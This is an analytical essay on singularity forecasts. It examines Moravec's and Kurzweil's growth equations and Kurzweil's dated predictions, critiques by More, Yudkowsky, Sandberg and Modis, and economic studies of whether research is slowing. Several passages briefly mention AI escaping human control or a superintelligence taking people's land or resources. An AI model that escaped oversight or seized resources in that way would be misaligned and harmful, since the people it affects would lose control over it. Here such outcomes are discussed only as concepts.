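Moravec thought the first equation was too pessimistic. In an email to Kurzweil in February 1999, he argued that innovations multiply one another's effects. If a better algorithm halves the work and a better circuit doubles the speed, together they give a fourfold gain, and ten such advances give a gain of about a thousandfold. Moravec (1999) therefore replaced V = c₁W with V = e^W in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*.

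V = e^W, so while people do all the research at a steady pace, W rises in a straight line and V grows exponentially. If computers do the research, dW/dt = V, and so dV/dt = V × dW/dt = V². This is the hyperbolic equation behind the doomsday forecast of 1960. If V = 1 at t = 0, the solution is V = 1/(1 − t), which grows without limit as t approaches 1.

Both models produce a steady Moore's law for the past, but for different reasons. In Kurzweil's model, computers have been helping to improve computers all along, and this feedback can produce exponential growth at most. In Moravec's, people produced the exponential growth on their own, and the feedback has hardly started. A long record of steady doubling therefore cannot show which model is right about a world where machines do the research.

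Moravec soon decided that V = e^W was "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete and a larger stock takes more computing to search. He tried weaker assumptions, but computing power still reached infinity in a finite time when V was e raised to the square root or fourth root of W, and even when V was only W². The W² case requires only that the power of each computer and the number of computers both be proportional to knowledge. Kurzweil and Moravec agreed that the truth lay somewhere between V = W and V = e^W, which left open whether computing power would reach infinity.

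Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, looked for the exact point at which growth becomes fast enough to reach infinity in a finite time. He found that when the growth rate of x is a power of x, any exponent above 1 is enough, as Sandberg's equation also shows. With an exponent of 1.1, each doubling takes about 93% as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time.

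Some growth rules between dx/dt = x and dx/dt = x^1.1 do not take x to infinity at a finite date. Under dx/dt = x(1 + log x), where log is the natural logarithm, later doublings take times roughly proportional to 1/10, 1/11, 1/12 and so on. The sum of these fractions grows without limit, so x stays finite at every date. It grows as a double exponential. If the bracket is squared, x reaches infinity at a finite date.

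The table compares these rules for a quantity that starts at 1 and at first grows by 10% a year.

| Growth proportional to | Year 5 | Year 20 | Year 50 | Becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1.65 | 7.39 | 148 | never |
| x^1.1 | 1.67 | 9.31 | 1,024 | year 100 |
| x(1 + log x) | 1.91 | 595 | about 10⁶⁴ | never |
| x² | 2.00 | | | year 10 |
| x(1 + log x)² | 2.72 | | | year 10 |

Kurzweil calls a future in which change becomes infinite at some date a "wall", since nobody could see past it, and he calls fast but finite growth a "surge". In his dialogue with More, he attributes the choice between them to "a rather subtle difference in our assumptions". Part of that difference concerns networks. In the 2005 appendix, he argues for the rule with a single logarithm on the grounds that a network's value to each user rises with the logarithm of its size. Robert Metcalfe, who invented the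 Ethernet system for linking computers, had proposed that this value rises in proportion to size. Kurzweil objected that the internet does not become twice as useful to him when it doubles in size. If Metcalfe's rule held for knowledge, the extra term would be W² and the model would have a wall.

Besides the value of an internet connection, Kurzweil gave two other reasons for expecting a surge rather than a wall. His data seemed to match a double exponential, and he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine with finite matter and energy. The second reason is sound, but it also counts against extrapolating the surge. The double exponential in the table reaches 10⁶⁴ by year 50, when the rule with a wall has reached only 1,024, and the Earth contains only about 10⁵⁰ atoms. A surge can exhaust every physical resource long before a wall would have arrived, so we can learn little about how fast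 life will change from whether a formula ends in infinity.

The equations also treat feedback as instantaneous. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a later analysis published by the research group Forethought, finds that growth cannot become infinite unless the time each feedback cycle takes rapidly approaches zero. If engineers need at least a month to build each new generation of computers, at most twelve generations fit into a year, so knowledge stays finite even if every generation squares it.

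### Kurzweil's dates

To predict from the curve when computers would match the human brain, Kurzweil needed an estimate of the brain's computing speed. In 2001 he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second in each connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. In 2005 he used 10¹⁶, his estimate for a simulation that reproduces what each brain region does. He thought simulating the detailed behaviour of every neuron and connection would take about 10¹⁹.

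| Forecast | Date | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| A supercomputer matches one brain's computation | 2010 | hardware trend |
| $1,000 buys one brain's computation | about 2023 | fitted curve |
| Software models of human intelligence | mid-2020s | brain research |
| A computer passes the Turing test | 2029 | hardware and brain research |
| One cent buys one brain's computation | about 2037 | fitted curve |
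| The singularity | about 2045 | total computing power and related technologies |
| $1,000 buys the computation of ten billion brains | about 2049 | fitted curve |
| One cent buys the computation of ten billion brains | about 2059 | fitted curve |

The dates from the fitted curve follow from the formula. Using the estimate of 10¹⁹, which is a thousand times larger, moves the date for one brain only from 2023 to about 2031. Kurzweil also assumed that neural network calculations would be at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary ones, which he equated with about six years of progress.

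The date for human-level AI is less secure, because such AI needs software. A machine passes the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, if a judge cannot tell its written conversation from a person's. Kurzweil publicly bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a machine would pass by 2029. He conceded to More that programmers' productivity was doubling only about every six years, compared with every year for hardware. At that pace, programmers would become about 23 times more productive between 2002 and 2029.

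Kurzweil expected to close the gap by copying the brain. By his count, researchers had already modelled at least two dozen of its several hundred regions, and the resolution of brain scans was doubling every year. But a sharper scan shows where the connections are without explaining what they do, and the regions researchers understood first may have been the easiest. He used copying the brain as evidence that there was at least one way to reach human-level AI, and did not claim it was the only one.

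Kurzweil placed the singularity sixteen years after he expected a machine to pass the Turing test. He did not think that a single machine of human ability would transform life at once, because biotechnology, nanotechnology and links between brains and computers would need time to mature. His 2005 book also sets a numerical threshold of a billion times the computing power of all human brains. A trillion dollars a year would buy that much once $1,000 buys the equivalent of all human brains, which he expected by the mid-2040s, slightly earlier than the 2049 in the book's appendix. The growth curve does not change at a factor of a billion, so the date depends on his judgment that this much computation would be enough for a singularity.

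### What the 2024 book kept and changed

In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil kept his predicted dates of 2029 and 2045, and his explanation that each advance in information technology makes the next one easier to design. But he now describes the growth of computing per dollar as a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale, which is ordinary exponential growth. Computing per dollar doubles about every sixteen months in this account, slower than the yearly doubling he reported in 2001.

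By Kurzweil's new figures, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computation in 2023 as in 2005. His 2001 formula implies an increase of about 220,000 times, roughly twenty times more. At the newer pace of one doubling every sixteen months, making up the difference would take nearly six years. The delay is longer for later dates. Going from the computation of one brain to that of ten billion takes 33 doublings, which would take 44 years at the newer pace but 26 under the old formula, because its growth rate rises.

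The 2045 date still stands partly because it now refers to a different event. In the 2024 book, Kurzweil expects people to connect their brains to computers in the 2030s, multiplying their mental capacity thousands of times, and to extend their minds "many millions-fold by 2045". Going from thousands to millions takes ten doublings, or a little over thirteen years, so the new version is consistent with the slower trend. It also requires less computation, since ten billion people with minds ten million times larger would together equal 10¹⁷ brains, compared with 10¹⁹ in the 2005 version.

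Kurzweil also moved the "knee of the curve", the point where he thinks exponential growth becomes explosive. In 2005 he wrote that technology was beginning to reach it, and in 2024 he wrote that the sharply steepening part had begun in the early 2020s. No year on an exponential curve is special, so changing the graph's vertical scale moves the apparent bend.

### Why he thought the future could be described

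As an inventor in the 1970s, Kurzweil noticed that most inventions failed because they came at the wrong time. He began to track trends so he could design products for the technology that would exist when they were ready. He came to believe that the combined result of many projects is predictable even if each project is not.

Kurzweil's best example is the Human Genome Project. By 1990, he says, scientists had spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the genome, and sceptics expected the rest to take a century or more. If the amount transcribed doubles every year, the whole job takes between thirteen and fourteen years. A forecaster could have worked that out without knowing how future sequencing machines would work, but would have learned very little from it about which diseases the genome would help doctors cure. Such trends predict how much of something people will have, but Vinge's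 doubts were about what superhuman minds would do with it.

Kurzweil admitted that he found it hard to look past the singularity, and that he had stopped at that point when he finished his first book in the 1980s. But he thought people can think abstractly enough to make "meaningful statements" about life afterwards, because they can build mental models of things they have never encountered. He predicted that robots the size of blood cells would enter the brain's capillaries and replace the signals from the senses with those of a virtual world, where people could take on other bodies. Most intelligence would be nonbiological. Superhuman minds would use only a trivial part of their power to look after people who chose to remain as they were, who would see them as devoted servants.

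Kurzweil's forecast that superhuman minds will be devoted servants is the boldest of these, because it concerns what those minds will want. His reason was that they would still belong to human civilization, since they would come from human designs and from people who had merged with machines. That origin is weak evidence about their motives, because humans would also have designed Bostrom's hypothetical superintelligence that turns the universe into park benches.

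The merger is also Kurzweil's main reason for rejecting Vinge's horizon. If people become more intelligent as technology advances, they can follow changes that would baffle them today. He told More that someone will always be able to understand the changes, although that someone may be a superintelligence, so everybody else may not understand them. Like Moravec's remark about riding the curve, this claim is about understanding events as they happen, not imagining them decades earlier.

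The disagreement with Vinge is partly about speed. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005), Vinge listed *The Singularity Is Near* as an example of a soft takeoff, and later conceded that unintelligibility might not matter to people who became more intelligent along the way. Kurzweil has moved in the other direction, explaining in 2024 that he uses "singularity" as a metaphor for people's inability to comprehend so radical a shift with their current intelligence. He still expected them to adapt as it happened and forecast what the technology would be able to do, but he wrote that "we cannot say with confidence what life will be like after the Singularity".

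## 2002 to 2011: versions of the singularity that contradict each other

Kurzweil and Vinge both wrote about the singularity, but Kurzweil used a curve to predict dates as far ahead as 2059, while Vinge held that nobody could predict what would happen after the first superhuman mind. During the 2000s, several writers distinguished the meanings of the word and found that some contradict each other.

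### More's three definitions

In their dialogue of February 2002, More and Kurzweil tried to settle what they were talking about. More offered three definitions:

- **A wall or prediction horizon.** Change becomes so fast and deep that people cannot sensibly conceive of life afterwards.
- **A runaway of AI**, which More associated with Moravec. Superintelligence follows at once from human-level AI, and people have no guaranteed place in the result.
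- **A surge.** Progress keeps accelerating at a finite rate and quickly, by historical standards, carries people to a condition without ageing and with far greater intelligence. Some may get there before others.

More expected the surge. He thought it would come no earlier than 2020 and probably no later than 2100, and his best guess was around the middle of the century. In 1998 he had predicted "a Surge, not a Singularity", but within four years the word "singularity" had come to include the surge.

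A forecast of "the singularity by 2045" is therefore several forecasts. If people in 2045 had stopped ageing and had much better minds, but no AI had escaped human control, the forecast would be right about the surge but wrong about the runaway. The first two definitions are also hard to reconcile, because "machines will leave people behind" is a claim about life beyond the wall, which is supposed to be unimaginable.

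More was worried that a singularity with a fixed date would attract people looking for salvation. He already knew of life-extension advocates who apparently did not exercise or eat well because they expected medicine to cure ageing in time. A date also affects financial decisions, because someone who expects ordinary human life to end in twenty-five years has less reason to save than someone who expects it to last another fifty, and may prefer to spend.

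### Yudkowsky's three schools

Yudkowsky's 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute divides singularity writers into three schools, each with a mild claim and a strong one.

| School | Mild claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect | Progress follows smooth curves, so people can date new technologies fairly precisely | Kurzweil |
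| Event horizon | Minds better than human ones will make a future different in kind | Only an equally intelligent mind could know what they would do, so the future is absolutely unpredictable | Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | More intelligent minds can use their intelligence to become more intelligent still | Each improvement sets off more than one further improvement on average, until physical limits intervene | Good, Yudkowsky |

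The mild claims support one another. If technology is accelerating, superhuman minds may arrive sooner, and if such minds can improve themselves, they are more likely to make the future strange.

Yudkowsky illustrated the conflict between the strong claims with a forecaster who describes 2099 by extending Moore's law past the arrival of superhuman AI. The forecast requires guessing what superhuman minds will do, which the horizon school says is impossible. It also assumes that chips will keep improving at the old pace, although the explosion school expects progress to speed up once machines do the research. The strong horizon and explosion claims also conflict with each other, because if superhuman minds were absolutely unpredictable, nobody could know that they would go on improving themselves.

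In the explosion school's strong claim, improvements multiply like fissions in a nuclear chain reaction, and the outcome depends on whether each one leads, on average, to more or less than one other. If the average is 0.99, a single improvement leads to about 100 in total, including itself, before the process dies out. If the average is 1.01, the number of improvements per round grows by 1% each round until something outside the process limits it. Rounds can take different lengths of time, so such an explosion need not follow a smooth curve, and extrapolating one may not predict when it will happen.

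Few people held the strong claims consistently. In 1998, Vinge defended absolute unpredictability only as an intuition, and Kurzweil had never accepted it. The contradiction mainly affects readers who combine one school's date with another's warning that what follows cannot be imagined.

### Sandberg's survey

Sandberg found other meanings that neither More nor Yudkowsky had used. In one, the singularity is a crisis that growing complexity makes unavoidable. In another, it is a shift to a new form of organization, as when single cells combined into animals. In a third, it is the inflexion point of an S-curve, where growth is fastest and begins to slow.

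Defining the singularity as an inflexion point produces the oddest results. Sandberg cites a model by D. J. LePoire that fits S-curves to the history of physics and puts the midpoint in 1925, so the singularity in physics would have come before the first electronic computer. Yudkowsky complained that the inflexion point was only a definition, because nothing of interest followed from it. The other schools argue from premises to conclusions.

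In his survey, Sandberg also says that historical statistics can test whether growth has been exponential or faster. They probably cannot support or refute an intelligence explosion or a prediction horizon, because those depend on what happens after machines surpass people. He found many models of growth, hardly any of how an intelligence explosion would work, and few of how predictable the future is. The shortage of models of predictability surprised him less, since experts are usually poor at long-term forecasting even without a singularity.

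### Why a dated singularity conflicts with an unknowable one

The argument for a contradiction has five steps:

1. Nobody has observed the singularity, so anyone who dates it must extend some regularity from the past, such as the falling price of computation.
2. The date is reliable only if that regularity continues until the event.
3. The strong horizon claim holds that after the event, past regularities are no guide at all.
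4. Whoever describes 2045 or 2099 by extending a curve through the event relies on a past regularity after it.
5. That person therefore denies the strong horizon claim.

Kurzweil put the singularity in about 2045 but also made forecasts for 2049 and 2059. This was consistent with his view that people could make meaningful statements about the world after the singularity. He told More that he did not rely only on the formulas, because he could also describe each stage of the transition as the likely effect of the one before. But the whole sequence becomes less likely with each added stage. If each of five stages has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence has a chance of about 33%.

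The argument does not apply to someone who predicts when the singularity will happen but nothing after it. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* (2005), Vinge required exponential growth in hardware to continue only "at least long enough to create our post-human successors". Trends could hold until the event and fail afterwards, so using them to date it does not contradict the claim that life after it cannot be imagined.

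However, this escape means that the trend supports only the date. A century of steadily cheaper computation would look the same whether superhuman minds turned out to be baffling or easy to understand, so the claim that there is a horizon needs a separate argument about those minds.

The trend must also last until the event, and there is reason to doubt that it would. World population stopped following the doomsday curve's accelerating growth more than six decades before the date when the formula predicted an infinite population.

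Machines that approach human ability would probably change the trend too. Suppose computers need ten more doublings to match the brain, at two years each, which takes 20 years. If machines do enough of the research to double the pace after the fifth doubling, the wait falls to 15 years. If chips become harder to improve and the last five doublings take four years each, the wait rises to 30 years. So a forecaster can give a range of dates, but not a particular year.

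More raised a similar problem about the rest of society. He had argued in 1998 that organizations are slow to change, so Kurzweil's equations might overstate early progress. They might also understate progress in the last stages, once people could alter their own minds and habits. Kurzweil answered that slow parts of society do not hold back fast ones, and that farmers who plough with oxen have not slowed Intel. This is a good defence of a forecast about chips, but a weaker one of a forecast that human life will be transformed, because those farmers' lives are part of human life.

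*What is the Singularity?*, from Transpolitica, still treats the singularity as unpredictable but does not give it a date. It argues that software does not improve along a smooth curve and that one breakthrough can lead to unexpectedly wide progress, as happened with neural networks around 2012. To show that people can be sure of a profound change without knowing its details, it uses the example of a terrorist's nuclear bomb with a radioactive trigger. Nobody can say when the bomb will explode, but everybody knows that the result will be devastating. The example works because people already know what bombs do. Vinge, by contrast, gave a rough date for the singularity but claimed no knowledge of what would follow.

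### A horizon that moves

More divided his first definition into two versions. One puts the prediction horizon at a fixed date. In the other, people can foresee fewer years ahead as progress accelerates, but the horizon keeps moving to later dates.

This can be quantified using Kurzweil's claim that the rate of progress doubles every decade. Suppose a forecaster can foresee a fixed amount of change, equal to 20 years of progress at the rate in 2000.

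| Standing in | Years of foresight | Can see until about |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 12.5 | 2012 |
| 2010 | 7.6 | 2017 |
| 2020 | 4.3 | 2024 |
| 2030 | 2.3 | 2032 |
| 2040 | 1.2 | 2041 |

Foresight shrinks from over twelve years to little more than one, but no row marks a fixed limit on how far ahead the forecaster can see. The year 2045 is no more of a barrier than 2013 was to someone in 2000.

A fixed wall requires growth that becomes infinite. The hyperbolic curve from the first section starts at 1 and becomes infinite in year 50. At the start, a forecaster who can see ahead until the quantity has risen by 3 can see to year 37.5. In year 40 the same forecaster can see nearly to year 44, and in year 49 only three weeks ahead, but never past year 50. Kurzweil expected growth to stay finite, so his singularity has no such wall.

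Even if the horizon of what people can foresee moves forward with time, they can still be unprepared. A city planning a railway to last fifty years has to decide now, and it won't help the city that planners in 2040 will understand 2041.

The moving horizon also assumes that change is continuous. On the email list that Hanson later used for his debate, Ramez Naam suggested in October 1997 that there was no event horizon, only an "event fog" that thickened with distance. Yudkowsky replied that after a few rounds of self-improvement a superintelligence would be so deep in the fog that its gradual thickening no longer mattered. If that happened within days, nobody would have time to approach it gradually. They disagreed mostly about speed, since Naam's fog suits a soft takeoff and Yudkowsky's answer suits a hard one.

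If changes will always be "comprehensible to someone", as Kurzweil claims, the horizon depends on the person as well as the date. A person with an enhanced mind might follow events that an unenhanced person could not. In a July 1998 reply to Hanson and others, Damien Sullivan had compared the unenhanced observer to an old processor that tries to break codes a much newer one changes every day, and finds the right answer too late to use it.

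### If the future was always unpredictable

Critics of the singularity make a simpler objection, that if a singularity is a point past which people cannot predict, there is already one, and it moves forward as time passes. Nobody can say what the stock market will do next month or whether it will rain on a given day next spring, and forecasters have a poor record in general.

One of the few formal models of a prediction horizon supports the objection. Sandberg describes Kay Hamacher's model of a market where producers decide how much to make from the last price they saw. With some supply and demand curves, prices become chaotic and small errors in the starting price grow exponentially. If the error doubles each season, an initial uncertainty of 0.1% grows to about 100% after ten seasons. Measuring the starting price a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only ten more seasons.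 This is a true horizon, but an ordinary market produces it without superhuman minds, and each new observation of the price moves it forward.

Vinge's defenders can answer that markets and weather are unpredictable but still imaginable. The temperature in Paris next July is uncertain, but it will not be 200 degrees. Vinge claimed that people would be unable to imagine the possibilities at all. In the same reply to Hanson, Sullivan wrote that a science-fiction writer's job is to be wrong about the future, and that the writer is in trouble only when there is nothing to project.

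That answer deals with the examples of markets and weather, but the objection can also be made with historical changes that few people had imagined beforehand. Hardly anyone in the 1440s pictured a society where most adults could read, and people before language could not have pictured conversation. Railways, telegraphs and factories changed daily life so thoroughly in the nineteenth century that someone could argue the singularity has already happened. Proponents must either count such changes as singularities, and accept that the predicted one is not unique, or say how much harder to imagine the next change will be, which they cannot work out from growth curves or chaotic prices.

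### Predicting the win without the moves

In the 1997 exchange, Yudkowsky thought predicting a superhuman mind would be like simulating a modern processor with an abacus. In 2008, in *Belief in Intelligence*, he made the point behind the Deep Blue example, that people can predict a result without predicting the steps.

Yudkowsky imagined watching Kasparov play a weaker grandmaster, "Mr. G". He was too poor a player to tell their styles apart, so his guess about the next move would be the same whichever of them was moving. Yet he expected Kasparov to win, because he believed Kasparov was the better player. He therefore assigned most of the probability to the huge class of final positions in which Kasparov has won, and a loss would have counted against his belief.

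A traveller in a strange city is in the same position when a friend drives to the airport. The traveller cannot predict any of the turns but can confidently predict that the car will get there. The traveller can do this without a map, but must know that the friend wants to reach the airport, can plan a route and knows the streets well enough.

People act on such predictions. In the Conversations with Tyler episode *Garry Kasparov on AI, Chess, and the Future of Creativity (Ep. 22)*, Kasparov said he did not think the best human players still played against machines, "because you know the outcome".

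The observer also learns from being surprised, according to LessWrong's *Vingean uncertainty*. If Deep Blue makes a move that looked unlikely, the observer should expect to lose sooner, because Deep Blue has probably found a strong move. But the observer should expect to win sooner if the same move comes from a program that picks its moves at random from the observer's own guesses.

Readers of *Belief in Intelligence* objected that intelligence is not the only thing whose results can be predicted when its steps cannot. A thermostat set to 20°C keeps a room at that temperature, although nobody can say when the heating will switch on. The objection is correct and broadens the argument, because people can often predict the result of any process that keeps correcting itself towards a known target. Another reader pointed to a pinball, which follows an unpredictable path and still ends up in the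 hole. The odds at each bounce are enough to predict that ending, but the odds of each chess move are not enough to predict that Kasparov will win, since the random program chooses moves with the same odds and loses.

Deep Blue's moves are hard to predict partly because the calculations would take a person so long. A reader of Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* noted that a person could work through them on paper and so predict every move. If a program examines 100 million positions a second, a person checking one position a second would need more than three years to follow one second of its calculations. Predicting the moves this way is impractical, but the moves are not inconceivable.

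All these predictions start from a known goal, but the goals of a superhuman mind may be unknown. *Vingean uncertainty* gives a partial answer. Explorers who found a huge alien machine with metal pipes and superconducting cables could infer that the cables carried power efficiently without knowing what the power was for. Minds with very different goals would all need energy and materials, so people might foresee that a superhuman mind would gather them. People could infer little from this about how they would live, because such a mind might leave them alone, support them or take their land.

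Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, kept a narrower sense of "inconceivable". A mind is uncontainable in a domain if people cannot hold all its options in their heads. A strong chess program is uncontainable for a novice on the board, but the novice knows that it will not knock the board over. The real world has far more options than a chessboard, and a mind acting in it may use facts that people have not discovered. People would then fail to recognize its solution even if they saw it in advance. In Yudkowsky's example, someone in the eleventh century who wants a cooler house would understand running river water over the walls, but not a sketch of an air conditioner.

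The same person could easily imagine a cool house, though, and would notice on walking into one. Only the means were inconceivable, since people already wanted the result. Adams's ape, by contrast, had no wish to do mathematics, so it could imagine neither the methods nor the aim. The chess argument assumes that the observer understands the goal, so it would not help if superhuman minds, or people changed by them, came to want things that nobody can want now.

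## 2005 to 2023: testing whether change is accelerating

Kurzweil's dates, like most others, depend on the premise that technological change has been speeding up. Between 2005 and 2023, physicists, economists and sociologists tested this against lists of historical events, research budgets, national accounts and citations. Their results disagree, partly because they measured different things.

### The milestone chart

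Kurzweil's 2005 book opens with a chart called "Countdown to Singularity". Each point is an event, such as the origin of life, the invention of agriculture or the first personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago the event happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one. Both scales are logarithmic, and the points fall close to a straight line. Kurzweil puts two billion years between the first life and the first complex cells, and fourteen years between the personal computer and the World Wide Web.

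A straight line on these axes is easy to produce by accident. Suppose a historian knows recent history in detail and the distant past only in outline, and so picks one event from 10 years ago, one from 100 years ago, one from 1,000 and one from 10,000. The waits between them are 90, 900 and 9,000 years. Each wait is nine-tenths of the age of the earlier event, which gives a straight line whatever the events are. A historian choosing the same way in 1500 would get the same line, with events clustered just before that year.

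The axes also restrict where the points can go. The wait between one event and the next on a list cannot be longer than the time since the first, so no point can lie above the diagonal. Points could fall far below it only if the list included ancient events that were close together, and geologists can rarely date two events in the Cambrian period to within fourteen years of each other. Evenly spaced events would still produce a flat line, so the slope means either that change sped up or that people remember fewer events from further back. The chart does not show which.

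In *The Singularity*, a 2005 post for the *Washington Monthly*, Kevin Drum noticed that the chart stopped about thirty years before the book appeared. He extended the line to the previous month and found that major inventions should by then have been arriving about a week apart. Kurzweil answered by email that extending a line on two logarithmic axes is invalid, because a logarithmic scale of "years ago" cannot show the future. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (2006), he added that the charts were meant only to show past acceleration.

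He was right about the axes. On the chart, the frequency of events is inversely proportional to the time left before a fixed date, as in the doomsday equation. But that date is the day the chart counts back from, so the chart is not evidence for a singularity in 2045 or any other year.

### Modis on his own data

To show that the line did not depend on his own choice of events, Kurzweil drew a second chart that combined fifteen lists from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The physicist Theodore Modis had collected the data for two articles of his own, and he thought they were too weak to support this use. In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), Modis complained that one of the fifteen lists was just an average of thirteen others. Another had come without dates, so he had added them himself, and a third consisted of his own guesses. One came from an assignment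 that a biology professor had posted online. Only Sagan's list ran from the Big Bang to the twentieth century with its own dates.

Modis also objected to the exponential curve. He argued that all natural growth follows an S-curve, in which the growth rate depends both on how much growth has already happened and on how much remains. The standard formula is

X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀)))

where M is the ceiling, t₀ is the midpoint and α sets the steepness. Long before t₀ the curve is almost exactly exponential. By the time growth reaches 13% of the ceiling, the matching exponential is 15% too high, and at the midpoint it is twice as high as the S-curve.

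In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) fitted an exponential curve and an S-curve to 28 milestones, into which he had grouped 302 events. He assumed that all milestones are equally important and defined importance as the change a milestone brings multiplied by the time until the next one, so a milestone followed quickly by another must have brought a lot of change. On the exponential fit, each milestone brings about 2.1 times as much change as the last, so each wait is less than half as long as the one before. That fit put the next milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, with infinite change soon after 2022. The S-curve put the next two in 2033 and 2078.

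Twenty years after his first article on the subject, Modis, in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, reported that none of the milestones the exponential trend predicted by 2018 had appeared. He suggested that the one due in 2033 might be a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. The test depends on Modis's judgment of what counts as a milestone. Someone else could count the smartphone, gene editing with CRISPR or the neural networks of 2012, and no measurement would settle the disagreement.

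At the end of the 2012 paper, Modis recalls being told that he should have included Facebook, and asks whether Thomas Edison would have agreed. He acknowledges that people are more aware of recent events, and that this alone could explain the exponential pattern. If it does, his own S-curve is no more meaningful than the exponential, since he fitted both to the same list.

*Two breakthroughs per century per billion people* (2006) offers a simpler explanation, that more people make more breakthroughs. At the rate in the title, one billion people would make a breakthrough every 50 years, and 6.5 billion would make one about every eight years. This would be real acceleration, but it would end when population growth did. The rate does not fit Modis's list very well. In the Middle Ages, when about 300 million people were alive, breakthroughs should have come about every 170 years, but his list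 has a gap of about 900 years before the Renaissance.

### How far away is the ceiling?

Kurzweil accepts that exponential growth eventually levels off, but he expects this to happen long after the singularity. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist, asked in *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2000) whether such trends were just lines drawn through arbitrarily chosen points. Kurzweil replied that the trends became clearer as he added more points, and that each technology's S-curve gave way to another. This is a good answer for computers, whose speed and price anyone can check, but it doesn't help with the milestones because nobody can measure how important they are.

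Modis replied that a series of S-curves forms a larger S-curve with its own ceiling. He tried to estimate that ceiling from Kurzweil's "knee", the point where growth starts to look explosive. In 2006 he looked at world population, American oil production and the number of transistors on a chip, and found that each had already reached between 3% and 28% of its ceiling at the knee. He concluded that a trend at its knee has less than a hundredfold growth left. But he used only three examples, and the ceiling for transistors was a forecast.

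That forecast was too low. In 2012 Modis expected the number of transistors on a processor to grow at most eightfold, from about three billion to roughly 25 billion. By 2022 the largest processor had 114 billion. It joined two chips, but each had more than twice his limit. He also expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to pause at about 33% of the population for a decade. Ten years later, about two-thirds of the world's population was online. Modis's extrapolations were therefore no more reliable than Kurzweil's.

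### Counting innovations

Unlike Kurzweil, Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at an American naval research centre, concluded that innovation was slowing. In *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation* (2005), he took about 7,200 innovations from a published history of science and technology and divided the number in each period by the world's population. This rate peaked in 1873. By 2005 it had fallen to about seven innovations a year per billion people, the same as in 1600, and Huebner expected it to drop to the level of the Dark Ages by 2024. He also found that American patents per head had peaked in 1915.

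Most of the decline comes from dividing by population. The world had roughly 550 million people in 1600 and 6.5 billion in 2005, so seven innovations per billion people means about four a year in 1600 and 45 a year in 2005, a more than tenfold rise in the total. The total matters more for the claim that life is changing faster, because an invention made in one country can change life in all of them. The rate per person is a better guide to whether invention is getting harder, but world population is a poor measure of the number of inventors, since most people have never had the education or money to invent.

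The futurist John Smart objected that innovation increasingly happens inside machines, where historians do not see it. A history book may list the car once and leave out thousands of later improvements to engines and brakes. Historians also need time to recognize which recent inventions mattered. Both problems would make Huebner's count too low for recent decades. The milestone lists have the opposite bias, because people remember recent events more easily and so include too many of them.

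The patent trend has since reversed. American residents received about 167,000 patents in 2019, or roughly 500 per million people, compared with about 430 per million in 1915. The increase does not prove that people had become more inventive, because the number of patents also depends on the law and on how many examiners the government employs.

### More researchers for the same progress

Economists have a better way to ask whether invention is getting harder, which is to compare progress with the effort that goes into it. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb used a simple identity:

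growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

They estimated the effective number of researchers by dividing spending on research by the wages of skilled workers. If research productivity were constant, doubling the number of researchers would double the growth rate.

The number of transistors on a chip has grown steadily by about 35% a year, in line with Moore's law. Sustaining that pace in 2014 took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity had fallen by the same factor, or almost 7% a year. Bloom and colleagues also found that research productivity had declined in crops and medicine and among individual companies. Across the American economy, the number of researchers rose 23-fold after the 1930s while their productivity fell by a factor of 41, so growth slowed to about 56% of its earlier rate.

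These results depend on measuring progress in percentages. Intel's first microprocessor, in 1971, had 2,300 transistors, so a 35% gain added about 800. By 2014 a 35% gain added more than a billion. Each researcher had become far more productive if progress is measured in transistors added. Percentages are the right measure here because singularity forecasts extend percentage growth, and Bloom and colleagues show that people sustained that growth only by hiring ever more researchers. Hanson had suspected this in 1998. Critics of the intelligence explosion later used the same evidence to argue that machines would face the same difficulty.

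Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves had already offered an explanation. In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), they argued that the more scientists learn about a natural system, the more specialized knowledge they need to make further progress, and the more complicated their theories become. They called this the "complexity brake" and thought it applied above all to the brain. They also thought that faster computers could not produce human-level AI until somebody understood what the software should do. They did not rule out a singularity by 2045 but thought it would take unforeseeable breakthroughs.

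In his rebuttal, *Kurzweil responds* (2011), Kurzweil complained that Allen seemed not to have read his 2005 book. His main argument against this sort of objection was that the brain's design must be much simpler than the brain, because the design is in the genome, which by his estimate holds only 30 to 100 million bytes once the repetition is removed. This limits the length of the instructions but does not make them easy to understand. A short program can behave in very complicated ways, and the genome works only inside a living cell that already has the machinery to read it.

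Neither side foresaw how AI would advance. Researchers made AI systems far more capable by training large neural networks on huge amounts of text. They did not first have to work out how the brain thinks, so AI could advance even though the complexity brake may still be slowing neuroscience.

### Are discoveries becoming less disruptive?

Research could also be slowing down because discoveries are changing in kind. In *Papers and Patents Are Becoming Less Disruptive over Time* (2023), the sociologists Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk studied 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents using a measure called the CD index. It assumes that a disruptive paper makes earlier work obsolete, so later authors cite that paper but no longer cite its sources. The formula is

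CD = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

where a is the number of later papers that cite only the paper itself, b is the number that cite both the paper and its sources, and c is the number that cite only the sources. If 60 later papers cite only the paper, 20 cite both and 20 cite only the sources, the index is 0.4. It ranges from −1 to 1.

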